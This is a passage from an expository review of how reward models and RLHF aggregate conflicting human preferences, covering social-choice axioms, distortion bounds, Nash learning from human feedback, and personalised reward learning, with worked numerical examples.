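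The researchers then looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. Many work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. For each jailbreak prompt, they checked whether a reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one. They also measured how often the model agreed with annotators about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
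|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious scoring | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious scoring | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In cautious scoring, the researchers judged each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution instead of the mean. A harmful but helpful answer tends to have a high mean and a wide spread, so its 1st percentile falls below that of a refusal. The improvement comes entirely from this step. When the researchers used the means, both new models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did.

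The researchers tested what the reward models preferred but did not train a chatbot with them. The jailbreaks also date from 2023. Zhang, Wang and colleagues have since found that reward models that predict a spread of scores are poor at detecting real disagreement between annotators. The method may work better when the hidden context is a labelling criterion that splits the whole dataset in half than when it is a mixture of individual tastes.

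Cautious scoring is also a choice about whose preferences count. If a model could learn the true distribution of utilities in the example population, a sufficiently cautious score would be the worse-off group's utility under each response, which is 0.1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C. B would then score highest, although it is neither group's favourite. That may be a sensible compromise here, but the same rule would let a small group block a response that nearly everyone else wants, whether or not its objection is justified.

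### When the model reverses a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem assumes that the model can score every response independently. A real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it relies on features that different responses share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple case in which each response has a fixed list of numerical features and the reward is a weighted sum of them. It assumes each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of these features, but with their own weights.

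Ge and colleagues asked whether the fitted rewards satisfy two axioms, which in social choice theory are properties that a good rule should have. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers x to y, x gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the reward model must produce that ranking whenever it can. The researchers proved that when rewards are linear, Bradley–Terry fitting can violate both axioms, as can fitting with a broad class of other convex loss functions.

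For example, suppose the only features are helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose also that 60% of the annotators judge only by helpfulness, 40% judge only by harmlessness, and nobody makes mistakes. Every pair appears equally often in the data.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted score relative to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 6 | 0 | 0.51 |
| X | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Y | 0.1 | 5.1 | −0.005 |
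| Z | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Everyone prefers Y to Z, because Y is slightly better on both features. On the other five pairs, 60% prefer the more helpful response and 40% the more harmless one. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives weights of about 0.02 for helpfulness and −0.07 for harmlessness, so the model ranks Y below Z. This violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, the latter because the majority's ranking is W, X, Y, Z and a model that gave weight only to helpfulness would reproduce it.

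The model has only two weights to fit six pairs. The responses in the five disputed pairs differ much more than Y and Z do, so those pairs largely determine the weights. The best fit to their 60–40 splits gives harmlessness a negative weight. Ranking Y and Z the wrong way round barely raises the loss, because they are so alike. That comparison adds 0.696, while a tie would add 0.693.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the problem in terms of a limit on the model's weights. When annotators disagree, large weights increase the loss, because a confident prediction is badly wrong for whoever holds the other view. The weights therefore stay small, and the most common or largest differences between responses have the most influence on how the model allocates them.

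Ge and colleagues' own counterexample has six responses: three that annotators disagree about and a near-copy of each. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) found an incorrect parameter value in the proof, but say that correcting it establishes the theorem.

Ge and colleagues propose an alternative called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority vote. The rule fills the ranking from the top, each time adding the remaining response with the highest Copeland score, provided that some weighted sum of the features can still produce the ranking so far without reversing a unanimous preference. In the example, the Copeland scores of W, X, Y and Z are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the rule returns the majority's ranking.

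The rule always satisfies both axioms in this linear setting, but it requires the majority's preference on every pair. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the model must also be able to represent at least one ranking that respects unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues ensure this by assuming that every annotator ranks responses by a weighted sum. Fitting the model to the majority's choice on each pair is simpler and guarantees pairwise majority consistency, but not Pareto optimality. No rule that uses only majority preferences can guarantee Pareto optimality when rewards are linear.

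It is hard to defend a model that prefers a response everyone thinks is worse, although unanimity is rare in a large pool of annotators. Of the two axioms, majority consistency is more debatable. In the example population it requires the order A, B, C, the reverse of the order by average utility. A developer who wants to maximise average utility would consider pooled training at β = 1 a success, even though it goes against what most people prefer.

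### Whether larger models or better data would help

Real reward models are neural networks and can represent far more than a weighted sum of two features. If a model can assign any score to each response, Pareto optimality no longer fails in the standard case where everyone ranks all the responses, because a response that everyone prefers to another has a higher Borda count. The failure therefore comes from the model's limits, and a larger model might avoid it.

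Hollender and Kraiczy proved that this is not guaranteed. They kept annotators' preferences linear but let the reward be a polynomial in the features. For any fixed degree, fitting violates both axioms on some dataset. They also proved that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the network's parameters are suitably bounded.

These are worst-case results, so they do not show how often a reward model makes such mistakes. The proof also needs more complex datasets for more complex models. For a polynomial reward of degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward but 112 for degree 10. Such cases might be rare when a large network is trained on ordinary data.

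The same researchers then asked whether better data would help a linear model. They proved that, under suitable assumptions, Pareto optimality holds if the differences between the two responses in each pair all have the same length and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. No kind of difference can then dominate. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail. Real pairs are far less uniform, but developers have some control over which pairs they collect.

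Another possibility is to give some comparisons more weight in the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy present this as a direction for further study, and note that Procaccia and colleagues found a reweighting that deals with near-duplicate responses. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, credit Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighted loss that enforces both axioms, but Hollender and Kraiczy do not prove this.

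Nasipuri and colleagues take a more practical approach, letting each response's reward deviate from the weighted sum and looking for weights that keep both the deviations and the axiom violations small. They then discard the deviations, since only the weighted sum can score new responses. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, their method produced 16% fewer total violations than linear Bradley–Terry fitting. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem somewhat without changing how they collect comparisons.

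There are some conflicts that no reward model can represent. In the example population at β = 5, A beats C in 53% of comparisons, C beats B in 53%, and B beats A in 51%. This pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, can arise even though every person in the population has a consistent ranking. No set of scores can place A above C, C above B and B above A, so the model must get at least one of these pairs wrong.

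Dong and colleagues argue that richer features can expose more of these cycles. If a model's features don't distinguish A from C, no cycle arises, but the model also cannot learn whether people prefer A or C. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into error from missing distinctions and error from cycles. In experiments on simulated choices and on people's ratings of jokes and sushi, adding features reduced the error from missing distinctions and increased the error from cycles, and the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

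The increase in total error in that last finding presumably reflects how the models were fitted in practice, so it is weak evidence that developers should prefer simpler features. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, additional features should never raise the total error, because a model need not use them.

### Does real training data avoid the problem?

Reward models can go against majorities, but *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the way developers collect data prevents some of these failures, which would help explain why RLHF works as well as it does. Each pair of responses usually gets only one label, because paying several people to judge the same pair is expensive. The paper assumes that every pair of responses to a prompt gets a label from exactly one annotator, and that the model can give each response any score.

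Under these conditions, they proved that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency. It also satisfies Condorcet consistency, which means that a response that beats every other response by majority vote gets the highest score. This is because, with one label per pair, every recorded win rate is either 0 or 1, so ranking by Borda count is the same as ranking by number of wins. If one of n responses beats all the others, it has n − 1 wins and every other response has at most n − 2.

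The assumption about labels is fairly realistic for some datasets. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's annotators each ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, so every comparison among those responses came from one person. But datasets with several labels per pair, such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2, violate the assumption by design.

A bigger problem is that when each pair has a single label, the "majority" for that pair is one person, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this person agrees with most people. Suppose a different randomly chosen member of the example population judges each of the three pairs, and everyone picks their true favourite. The labels match the majority's order A, B, C only about 22% of the time, and they form a cycle 24% of the time. If one randomly chosen person judges all three pairs, the labels match the majority's order 60% of the time and group m's order the other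 40%.

The assumption that the model can score each response freely is also doubtful, because a reward model learns from thousands of prompts and applies what it learns from one to another. If many prompts offer a choice between a short answer and a long one, and each gets one label from a different person, short answers win about 60% of the time in the training data. Unless the model memorises every prompt, it will learn something close to this pooled win rate. The Borda count is then relevant again, even though no individual pair has conflicting labels.

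Xiao and colleagues themselves call RLHF's good behaviour "largely incidental" because it results from cost constraints. For developers who collect several labels per pair, they propose Copeland RLHF, which replaces each pair's labels with the majority choice before fitting the reward model. If everyone ranks all the responses and the reward model can give each response any score, this method satisfies both of Ge and colleagues' axioms as well as Condorcet consistency.

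In the earlier example with two inferior copies of C, Copeland RLHF would put A back in first place. But it treats a 51–49 vote the same as a 99–1 vote, so it discards even more information about the minority than pooled training does. It is therefore a good choice only for a developer who has already decided that the majority should prevail.

Xiao and colleagues also question whether a language model should always give the winning response. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, the model could produce that response 60% of the time. They call this preference matching and show that standard reward modelling achieves it if the pooled win rates fit a Bradley–Terry model and the language model produces each response with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's reward. Standard reward modelling fails a related condition meant to ensure fairness between subgroups.

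Even the basic version depends on the last step of training. If the reference policy produces every response equally often, the language model matches the win rates only when λ = 1. A smaller λ exaggerates the winning response's lead, as in the earlier example with A and B.

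## How much average welfare pooled training can lose

At β = 10, pooled training ranks A first in the example population. If nothing holds the policy near its starting point, it ends up always answering A, for an average utility of 0.46. Always answering C would average 0.58, about 1.26 times as much. A reference policy that produced the three responses equally often would average 0.51, so training from that starting point lowers average utility.

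Other populations could lose much more. Researchers measure the worst case with a ratio called distortion. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, taken for whichever possible population makes that ratio largest.

### Defining distortion

Write U(x) for the average utility of response x across the population, and U(π) for the average of U(x) over the responses that policy π produces. If a method f returns the policy π_f, then

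distortion of f = the maximum, over all populations, of U(π*) / U(π_f),

where π* is the policy that someone who knew everybody's utilities would choose. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means that in some population it delivers only half of what was possible.

The measure comes from voting theory, where it describes the welfare lost because ballots contain rankings rather than utilities. Dai and Fleisig proposed applying the idea to RLHF, but thought it hard to translate directly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) developed a full version in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Their model has one prompt and a fixed list of possible responses. Each annotator follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, with the same β for everyone, and the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from a distribution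 μ. The reward model can give each response any score, and the number of comparisons grows without limit. Any remaining loss therefore comes from the comparisons themselves or from the way the method combines them, and more data of the same kind would not remove it.

Distortion is a ratio, so it can change even when the welfare gap and everyone's choices stay the same. If everyone in the example population got 0.1 less from every response, the gap would still be 0.12, but distortion would rise from 1.26 to 1.33 (0.48 divided by 0.36). Distortion is also most sensitive to small differences in welfare in populations where even the best response gives people very little.

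### A loss that no method can avoid

Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10. For large β it is close to β/2. Formally, it is (½ + o(1))β, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as β grows.

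The proof uses a population whose comparisons contain no information. In this population, β = 10, and 4.8% of people have a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for all the others. The remaining 95.2% have a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.01 for each of the others. When the special response is compared with any other, the small group nearly always picks it and the large group picks the other response 52.5% of the time, so the special response wins exactly half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other responses also split evenly, because each person values those responses equally.

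Both responses in every pair are now equally likely to be preferred. The data would look the same whichever response was the special one, so a method can only guess. The special response has an average utility of 0.048, while each of the others has 0.0095, a fifth as much. With 100 responses, the best choice has 4.8 times the expected average utility of a random guess, and this ratio approaches 5 as the number of responses grows.

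The factor of 5 comes from the shape of the logistic curve. At β = 10, a utility difference of 0.01 moves a person's choice probability 2.5 percentage points away from an even split, while a difference of 1 moves it 50 points. The second difference is 100 times as large but has only 20 times the effect, so people with a lot at stake get a fifth of the influence their utilities would justify.

The loss in this population is large as a ratio but small in absolute terms, at about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 in the example population. Which of the two losses should worry a developer more depends on whether proportional losses matter in themselves.

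The size of the bound in practice also depends on β. Gölz and colleagues consider someone who picks a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of cases, which corresponds to a β of about 4.6 and a bound of 2.34. If the person made this mistake 10% of the time, β would be about 2.2 and the bound 1.37.

Noise helps here, as it did when the reward model ranked C first at β = 1. In classical voting theory, where people never make mistakes, the Borda count has infinite distortion. Restricting the form of people's utilities also gives better guarantees. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) assumes that utilities depend linearly on features of the response, and points out that adding duplicate responses does not change distortion measured this way.

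A method might also escape the bound if each person made two or more comparisons. In the population above, someone who picks the special response over one rival will probably pick it over the next one too, and a method that linked these choices could identify the special response. But Gölz and colleagues proved that the bound still applies to any method that rarely picks a Condorcet loser, a response that loses to every other response by majority vote. The Borda count and most other well-regarded voting rules avoid Condorcet losers, so they reject the special response if it narrowly loses every majority vote, even though it has the highest average utility.

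### How much worse the Borda count can be

Without a limit on KL divergence, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues proved that RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the bound above. That square is 1.17 at β = 1, 6.4 at β = 5 and 25 at β = 10. They also proved that the distortion is always higher than the bound itself, and at least about β when β is large. RLHF's distortion therefore lies between order β and order β². DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model.

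The upper limit follows from replacing the logistic curve with straight lines. For any two responses x and y, at β = 10,

0.5 · U(x) − 2.5 · U(y) ≤ (win rate of x over y) − ½ ≤ 2.5 · U(x) − 0.5 · U(y).

The coefficients are the earlier 50 points and 2.5 points, each divided by the utility difference that produced it and rounded slightly.

The Borda winner W wins at least half of its comparisons on average, so the right-hand inequality implies that the average response in the data has at most 5 times W's utility. Because the best response's Borda count is no higher than W's, the two inequalities together imply that its utility is at most 5 times W's plus 4 times the average response's. Substituting the first bound gives at most 25 times W's utility. The straight-line approximation is used twice, once for W's average win rate and once for the best response's, and each use contributes a factor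 of 5.

### Why staying near the reference policy makes it worse

In practice, developers limit how far the policy can move. Gölz and colleagues model this limit as a fixed cap on KL divergence and compare RLHF with the best policy under the same cap. They show that the usual penalty λ leads to the same policies, since each value of λ corresponds to some cap. With a cap, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β.

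Here is a version of their example at β = 10, with three new responses:

| Response | Utility for 99.9% of people | Utility for 0.1% | Average utility | Win rate against R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.06% |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.10% |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | – |

P is 100 times better than Q on average, and it wins 73% of their direct comparisons. But if R appears in the data 10,000 times as often as P or Q, the reward model's scores for P and Q depend almost entirely on their comparisons with R. Both almost always lose to R, but Q loses slightly less often because its few supporters are certain to pick it. As a result, the fitted score of Q is about 0.43 higher than that of P.

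Without a cap this would do no harm, because R has the highest score and is also the best response. Now suppose the reference policy produces P and Q half the time each and R with a probability of 10^(−100), and that the cap is log 2, or about 0.69. The policy can move almost entirely to P or to Q, but not to R, since raising R's probability to just 1% would take the divergence above 2. RLHF therefore moves the policy to Q, and average utility is about a hundredth of what it would be with P.

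The cap increases the welfare loss because it changes which scores matter. Without the cap, the reward model only has to be right about the top response. A capped policy has to choose among responses that the reference policy already produces, and their scores may depend mostly on comparisons with responses that it can't use. This would not matter if everyone had the same utilities, because one set of scores could fit all the win rates. When people disagree, there may be no such set, and the reward model is then less accurate on pairs that rarely appear in its training data.

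Gölz and colleagues proved that if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, then for any β, some ways of choosing pairs make RLHF's distortion arbitrarily large. They consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between anonymous chatbots, because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### Training as a game between two policies

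Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids this problem by using the win rates directly as payoffs in a game, without scores. Two players each choose a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and a random member of the population picks the better answer. A player's payoff is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. NLHF looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching.

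The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so neither player can expect to come out ahead in equilibrium. This means the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time, on average, against every allowed policy. Without a cap on KL divergence, this policy is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues explain that if one response beats every other by majority vote, the maximal lottery always chooses it. Otherwise it mixes several responses.

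The example population needs such a mixture at β = 5 because of its Condorcet cycle (A beats C, C beats B and B beats A). A policy that always gave the same answer would lose to a policy that always gave the answer that beats it. In a three-way cycle, the equilibrium gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, meaning the winner's share of their comparisons minus the loser's:

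| Response | Margin between the other two | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 points (C over B) | 40% |
| B | 6.6 points (A over C) | 42% |
| C | 2.7 points (B over A) | 18% |

This lottery answers B 42% of the time and C 18% of the time. Against an opponent who always answers A, it gains 2.7 points when it answers B and loses 6.6 points when it answers C, so its average gain is zero. The average is also zero against an opponent who always answers B or always answers C, so no opponent can beat the lottery on average.

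The lottery has an average utility of 0.498, and the best response's average is 1.16 times that. RLHF would choose A at this β, and the best response's average is 1.26 times A's. At β = 10, however, A beats both other responses, so NLHF also chooses A every time and loses as much average utility as RLHF.

NLHF's advantage lies in its worst case. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion equals the lower bound that no method can beat, whatever the population, the cap, the reference policy or the choice of comparison pairs. The proof is short. The equilibrium policy at least ties with every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. By the right-hand inequality above, at β = 10 this means that

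0 ≤ 2.5 · U(π_NLHF) − 0.5 · U(π*),

so π* is at most 5 times better. The straight-line approximation enters only once because the two policies meet directly, without a field of other responses in between. For the same reason, NLHF handles P, Q and R well. Neither player can produce R, so comparisons with R drop out of the game, and P beats Q.

Clones also cause fewer problems with maximal lotteries. In the earlier case with two inferior copies of C, A still beat every other response, so a maximal lottery would still choose A. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies never affect a maximal lottery, although near-copies can.

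### What randomised answers cost

A language model already samples its wording at random, so a lottery over answers needs no new mechanism at inference time. However, two people who ask the same question may get substantially different answers. This is easy to accept for a restaurant recommendation, but harder when one person gets a refusal and the other gets detailed instructions.

Users can also ask again. With the lottery above, someone who wants C has an 18% chance of getting it on the first attempt but a 62% chance of getting it at least once in five attempts. If most people wanted the model to withhold C, giving it 18% of the time would not keep it from anyone willing to keep asking. Testing is also harder, because testers can no longer learn what the model does from a single reply.

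A developer could remove the randomness by always giving the most probable answer, which here is B. The guarantee would then no longer apply, because C beats B. The change would do no harm in this population, since B gives both groups 0.5, while the lottery gives group M 0.54 and group m 0.43. But a developer who sees only the comparisons could not know that.

Finding the equilibrium is also harder than training on a score. It is a standard optimisation problem when the list of possible responses is short. Halpern and colleagues explain that for open-ended text, developers have to approximate the equilibrium through self-play, in which the policy trains against its own earlier or current versions. The guarantee applies to the exact equilibrium, so a policy that only approximates it may lose somewhat more average welfare.

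### Whether RLHF's worst case is realistic

The example with P, Q and R depends on an extreme mismatch between the data and the reference policy, which practically never produces the response that dominates the data. Gölz and colleagues acknowledged this and left open how RLHF performs when the compared responses come from the reference policy.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) study that case for RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme scores before the policy trains on them. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. In what they call a representative regime for the strength of the KL penalty, distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, it is of order β, which no method can improve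 on by more than a constant factor.

Because B is logarithmic, it grows slowly as the two distributions diverge. If no response is more than 10 times as common in one distribution as in the other, B is 2.3, and for a factor of 1,000 it is 6.9. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* accordingly describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The two papers share an author, Nika Haghtalab, and their results are compatible. The first shows that RLHF can fail exponentially if the distributions may differ in any way, and the second shows that this mismatch causes the failure. But the second result does not make RLHF as good as NLHF. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that RLHF's guarantee matches NLHF's only in how it grows with β, not in the exact factor. The guarantee also applies only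 to clipped rewards, so how well RLHF does without clipping remains open. A loss of order β can still matter. In the example population, RLHF chooses A at β = 10 even if the data and the reference policy both contain the three responses equally often.

The distributions match more closely in some pipelines than in others. In a first round of RLHF, developers often have annotators compare responses from the fine-tuned model that then serves as the reference policy, which is close to the favourable case. The match gets worse if they reuse those comparisons for a later model, or train on a public dataset such as PRISM, whose responses came from other models. Developers may also create a mismatch on purpose, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues did when they asked a model for responses with diverse values. This made sets with a traditional response four times as common. A fourfold change adds only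 about 1.4 to the logarithm, which seems worth accepting to learn what people think of such responses.

It is less clear how to measure B for long texts. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so small differences add up in the logarithm. If two models' log probabilities differ by 0.1 per word in the same direction, a 300-word response has a log ratio of 30, even though the models may write very similar answers. B could therefore be large in almost any pipeline that uses another model's responses if it is measured on exact texts, though it would usually be much smaller if measured on what the responses convey. Measuring what responses convey seems closer to how reward models work, since they generalise across wordings, but the theory treats each response separately.

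A pipeline that collects fresh comparisons of its own model's responses looks much more like Oko and colleagues' case than the exponential case. Training on old or borrowed comparisons is riskier, but only an unusual combination of preferences would produce a loss like the one in the example with P and Q.

There is little direct evidence about the size of the loss, because measuring it requires people's utilities as well as their choices. Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people as a stand-in for utilities. They simulated one comparison per person, with everyone always choosing the coffee they had rated higher, and trained NLHF on the results. The worst-case theory gives no guarantee for such error-free choices. Even so, NLHF gave the population as a whole more average utility than a reference policy that served every coffee equally often. The reference policy's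 distortion averaged only 1.12 for the worst-served of six overlapping groups, so NLHF's distortion for the whole population must have been lower than that.

The experiment did not include RLHF, and with only four coffees and a tight cap on KL divergence, no policy could have done very badly. The average also did not show that NLHF left several groups worse off than the untrained policy did. NLHF's distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28.

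## What must be known about each annotator before preferences can be weighed

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) has the best worst-case performance of any method that uses only anonymous comparisons, but at β = 10 it still chooses A in the example population, although C has the higher average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a population may contain two or more kinds of people, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from comparisons that don't show who made them.

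### Two populations with the same data

Suppose annotators compare only A and C, with β = 10. In the example population, A wins 58.9% of the comparisons, although C is better on average by 0.12. In a second population, everybody prefers A to C by 0.036 and so picks A 58.9% of the time. A developer who sees only anonymous choices gets the same data from both populations, but C is the better answer for the first and A for the second.

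Shirali and colleagues' proof covers any number of responses and any model in which choice probabilities change continuously with utility differences. It works by diluting strong preferences with people who don't care which response they get. In the example population, we can multiply every utility by 100 and add indifferent people until the original members make up only 1% of the total. C is still better by 0.12 on average, because the utility differences are 100 times larger and 1% of people have them. But the other 99% choose at random, so A wins 50.1% of the comparisons. If we exchange the utilities of A and C, A is better by 0.12 on average and wins 49.9%. With a factor of 1,000, the two win rates are 50.01% and 49.99%.

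As the factor grows, the results of any fixed number of comparisons get closer to coin flips, while the average utilities stay the same. This holds whichever ranking is correct. Three responses have six possible rankings, so a method that always had more than a one-in-six chance of returning the correct one would have to return each of the six more than a sixth of the time from the same coin flips. That is impossible because the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

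The problem doesn't depend on unrealistic differences in stakes, such as one person's being a thousand times as high as everyone else's. It also arises in the first pair of populations, where the utilities are modest.

### When the majority reveals the average

Pooled, anonymous comparisons are enough to recover the ranking by average utility if tastes are symmetric about the average (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025, *The Sign Estimator*). Symmetry means that for every kind of person whose utilities differ from the average in some way, there is an equally common kind whose utilities differ in exactly the opposite way. The bell-shaped distributions of taste that economists often use satisfy this condition.

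Under symmetry, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility. If x and y have the same average, everyone who leans towards x has a counterpart who leans equally towards y, so x wins half the comparisons. Raising x's average with the deviations fixed makes everyone more likely to pick x, so x wins more than half.

The developer therefore needs a reward model that agrees with the majority on as many pairs as possible. The logistic loss doesn't guarantee this, because it also fits the size of each majority. Aouad and colleagues replace it with the number of comparisons that the model predicts wrongly. This number changes in jumps, so ordinary training can't minimize it directly. They instead use a smooth approximation that gets closer to the exact count as training proceeds. When utilities are linear in the features of a response, the error shrinks in proportion to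 n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because symmetry rules out the populations that make recovery impossible. Aouad and colleagues note that recovery is impossible in general. Symmetry is a demanding assumption when a population has distinct groups. With two groups, it holds only if they are equally large, so any population with a lasting minority violates it. In the example population at β = 10, the Sign Estimator would return the majority's order A, B, C, which is the reverse of the order by average utility.

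A developer also cannot confirm symmetry from anonymous data. The second population above is symmetric, unlike the example population, but their comparisons of A and C look the same. A Condorcet cycle would disprove symmetry, however, because average utilities cannot form a cycle.

Aouad and colleagues tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They used a language model to estimate how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response to another, then fitted utilities to these estimates. With 200,000 simulated comparisons, a standard reward model ranked about 12% of pairs differently from the average utilities, compared with about 8% for the Sign Estimator. The simulated tastes were not exactly symmetric, so the method seems to work despite some departure from its assumption. But the simulated people were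 rather alike, with choice probabilities that differed by only 10 percentage points on average, and a population containing a minority with high stakes would be a harder test.

### What a second answer from the same person adds

When tastes may be asymmetric, it helps to know which answers came from the same person, even if that person is anonymous, because linked answers can reveal differences between populations that look identical when each answer is counted separately. Suppose every annotator compares A and C twice and makes independent mistakes. In the population where everyone slightly prefers A, 35% of people pick A both times. In the example population 58% do, because nearly all members of group M pick A every time.

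Shirali and colleagues use linked answers to estimate how much utility differences vary between people, then approximately correct the DPO loss for this variance. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured the wrong responses, while the corrected version favoured those with the highest average utility.

They also found an exact method, which requires a member of every type to judge every pair and keeps only the unanimous verdicts. Suppose there are five equally common types, three with group M's utilities and two with group m's. At β = 10, unanimous panels choose C over A about 400 times as often as A over C, which reflects the average utilities exactly, but only about six panels in a million are unanimous. Shirali and colleagues proved that this waste is unavoidable with more than three types. Any loss of the kind they study, which trains the language model directly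 and reliably finds the best policy, must then ignore every disagreement.

The researchers tried the unanimous method on Llama 3 with three simulated types of user who cared only about length. DPO's agreement with the average utilities rose from 67.4% to 71.7%, and a reward model's from 89.6% to 93.9%. They labelled the data by drawing new choices until all three types agreed, which would be costly with real people. They suggest that learning a separate reward for each type and averaging them may be more practical.

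### Learning a separate reward for each person

One person's comparisons are rarely enough to train a whole reward model. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, therefore let people share most of the model. The reward of response x for person i is

r_i(x) = w_i · h(x),

where h(x) is a short list of k features that the model learns from everyone's comparisons, and w_i is a list of k weights for that person. In the example population, one feature would nearly be enough. If it measured how long and cautious a response is, members of group M would have a small negative weight and members of group m a larger positive one.

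The method first learns the shared features and each person's weights together, from comparisons tagged with the annotator's identity. It then trains a policy for each person, favoring responses that score well under every reward function consistent with that person's data. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and learns only that user's weights.

Sharing features across annotators greatly reduces the data needed to learn their preferences. Suppose the language model represents each response as 4,000 numbers and there are 1,000 annotators. Separate linear reward models would need 4 million weights in total. With ten shared features, 40,000 weights define the features and 10,000 more, ten for each annotator, represent individual preferences.

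The theory doesn't give a fixed number of comparisons per person. One part of the error shrinks as the whole dataset grows, but another shrinks only as √(k/n), where k is the number of shared features and n is the number of comparisons from each person. Park and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this second part in general, so halving it takes four times as many answers from each person, however many other people take part. The guarantee also assumes that annotators' weights on the features vary in all k directions. If hardly any annotator has a certain taste, the shared features may not capture it.

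Clustering needs less data from each person. It fits one reward function to each of a chosen number of clusters and assigns each person to the cluster whose function best explains their choices. This misrepresents people who differ from the rest of their cluster, and more data will not fix it. Aouad and colleagues tested another clustering algorithm on simulated annotators who made five comparisons each. Two clusters worked better than one pooled reward model, but performance worsened with three or five. The Sign Estimator, which ignores who made each comparison, did better than all of these.

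*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains an encoder, a network that reads several comparisons by one person and returns a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that summarises that person's tastes. The reward model then uses z to score responses. Training adjusts both the encoder and the reward model so that the scores predict the same person's other choices, with a penalty that keeps the distribution of z close to a standard one. A new user answers a few questions and gets personalised scores without further training.

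The tests used simulated users. In one dataset, users ranked four kinds of pet. In the others, each user judged responses by a single criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty, and the encoder saw the equivalent of two to eight survey answers. The table shows how often reward models based on GPT-2, a small language model, predicted a user's choice.

| Simulated users | Standard reward model | Distributional preference learning | Variational preference learning |
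|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, pets, contested pairs only | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two types, helpfulness or honesty | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four types, one criterion each | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The standard model scored near 50% partly because the researchers removed pairs on which all users agreed. The drop from 74.8% to 61.5% is more worrying, since real people differ in many more than four ways. Asking the questions that reveal the most about z can help. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

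The number of questions needed also depends on choice precision, β. In the example population at β = 10, one choice between A and C places at least 98% of people in the right group. At β = 1, placing 95% correctly takes about 25 such choices.

Precise choices make groups easier to find but make the strength of each group's preferences harder to measure. At β = 50, a member of group m who prefers C to A by 0.1 picks it 99.3% of the time, while one who prefers it by 0.9 practically always picks it. Telling the two apart by repeating the question would take hundreds of answers.

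### Putting separate rewards on one scale

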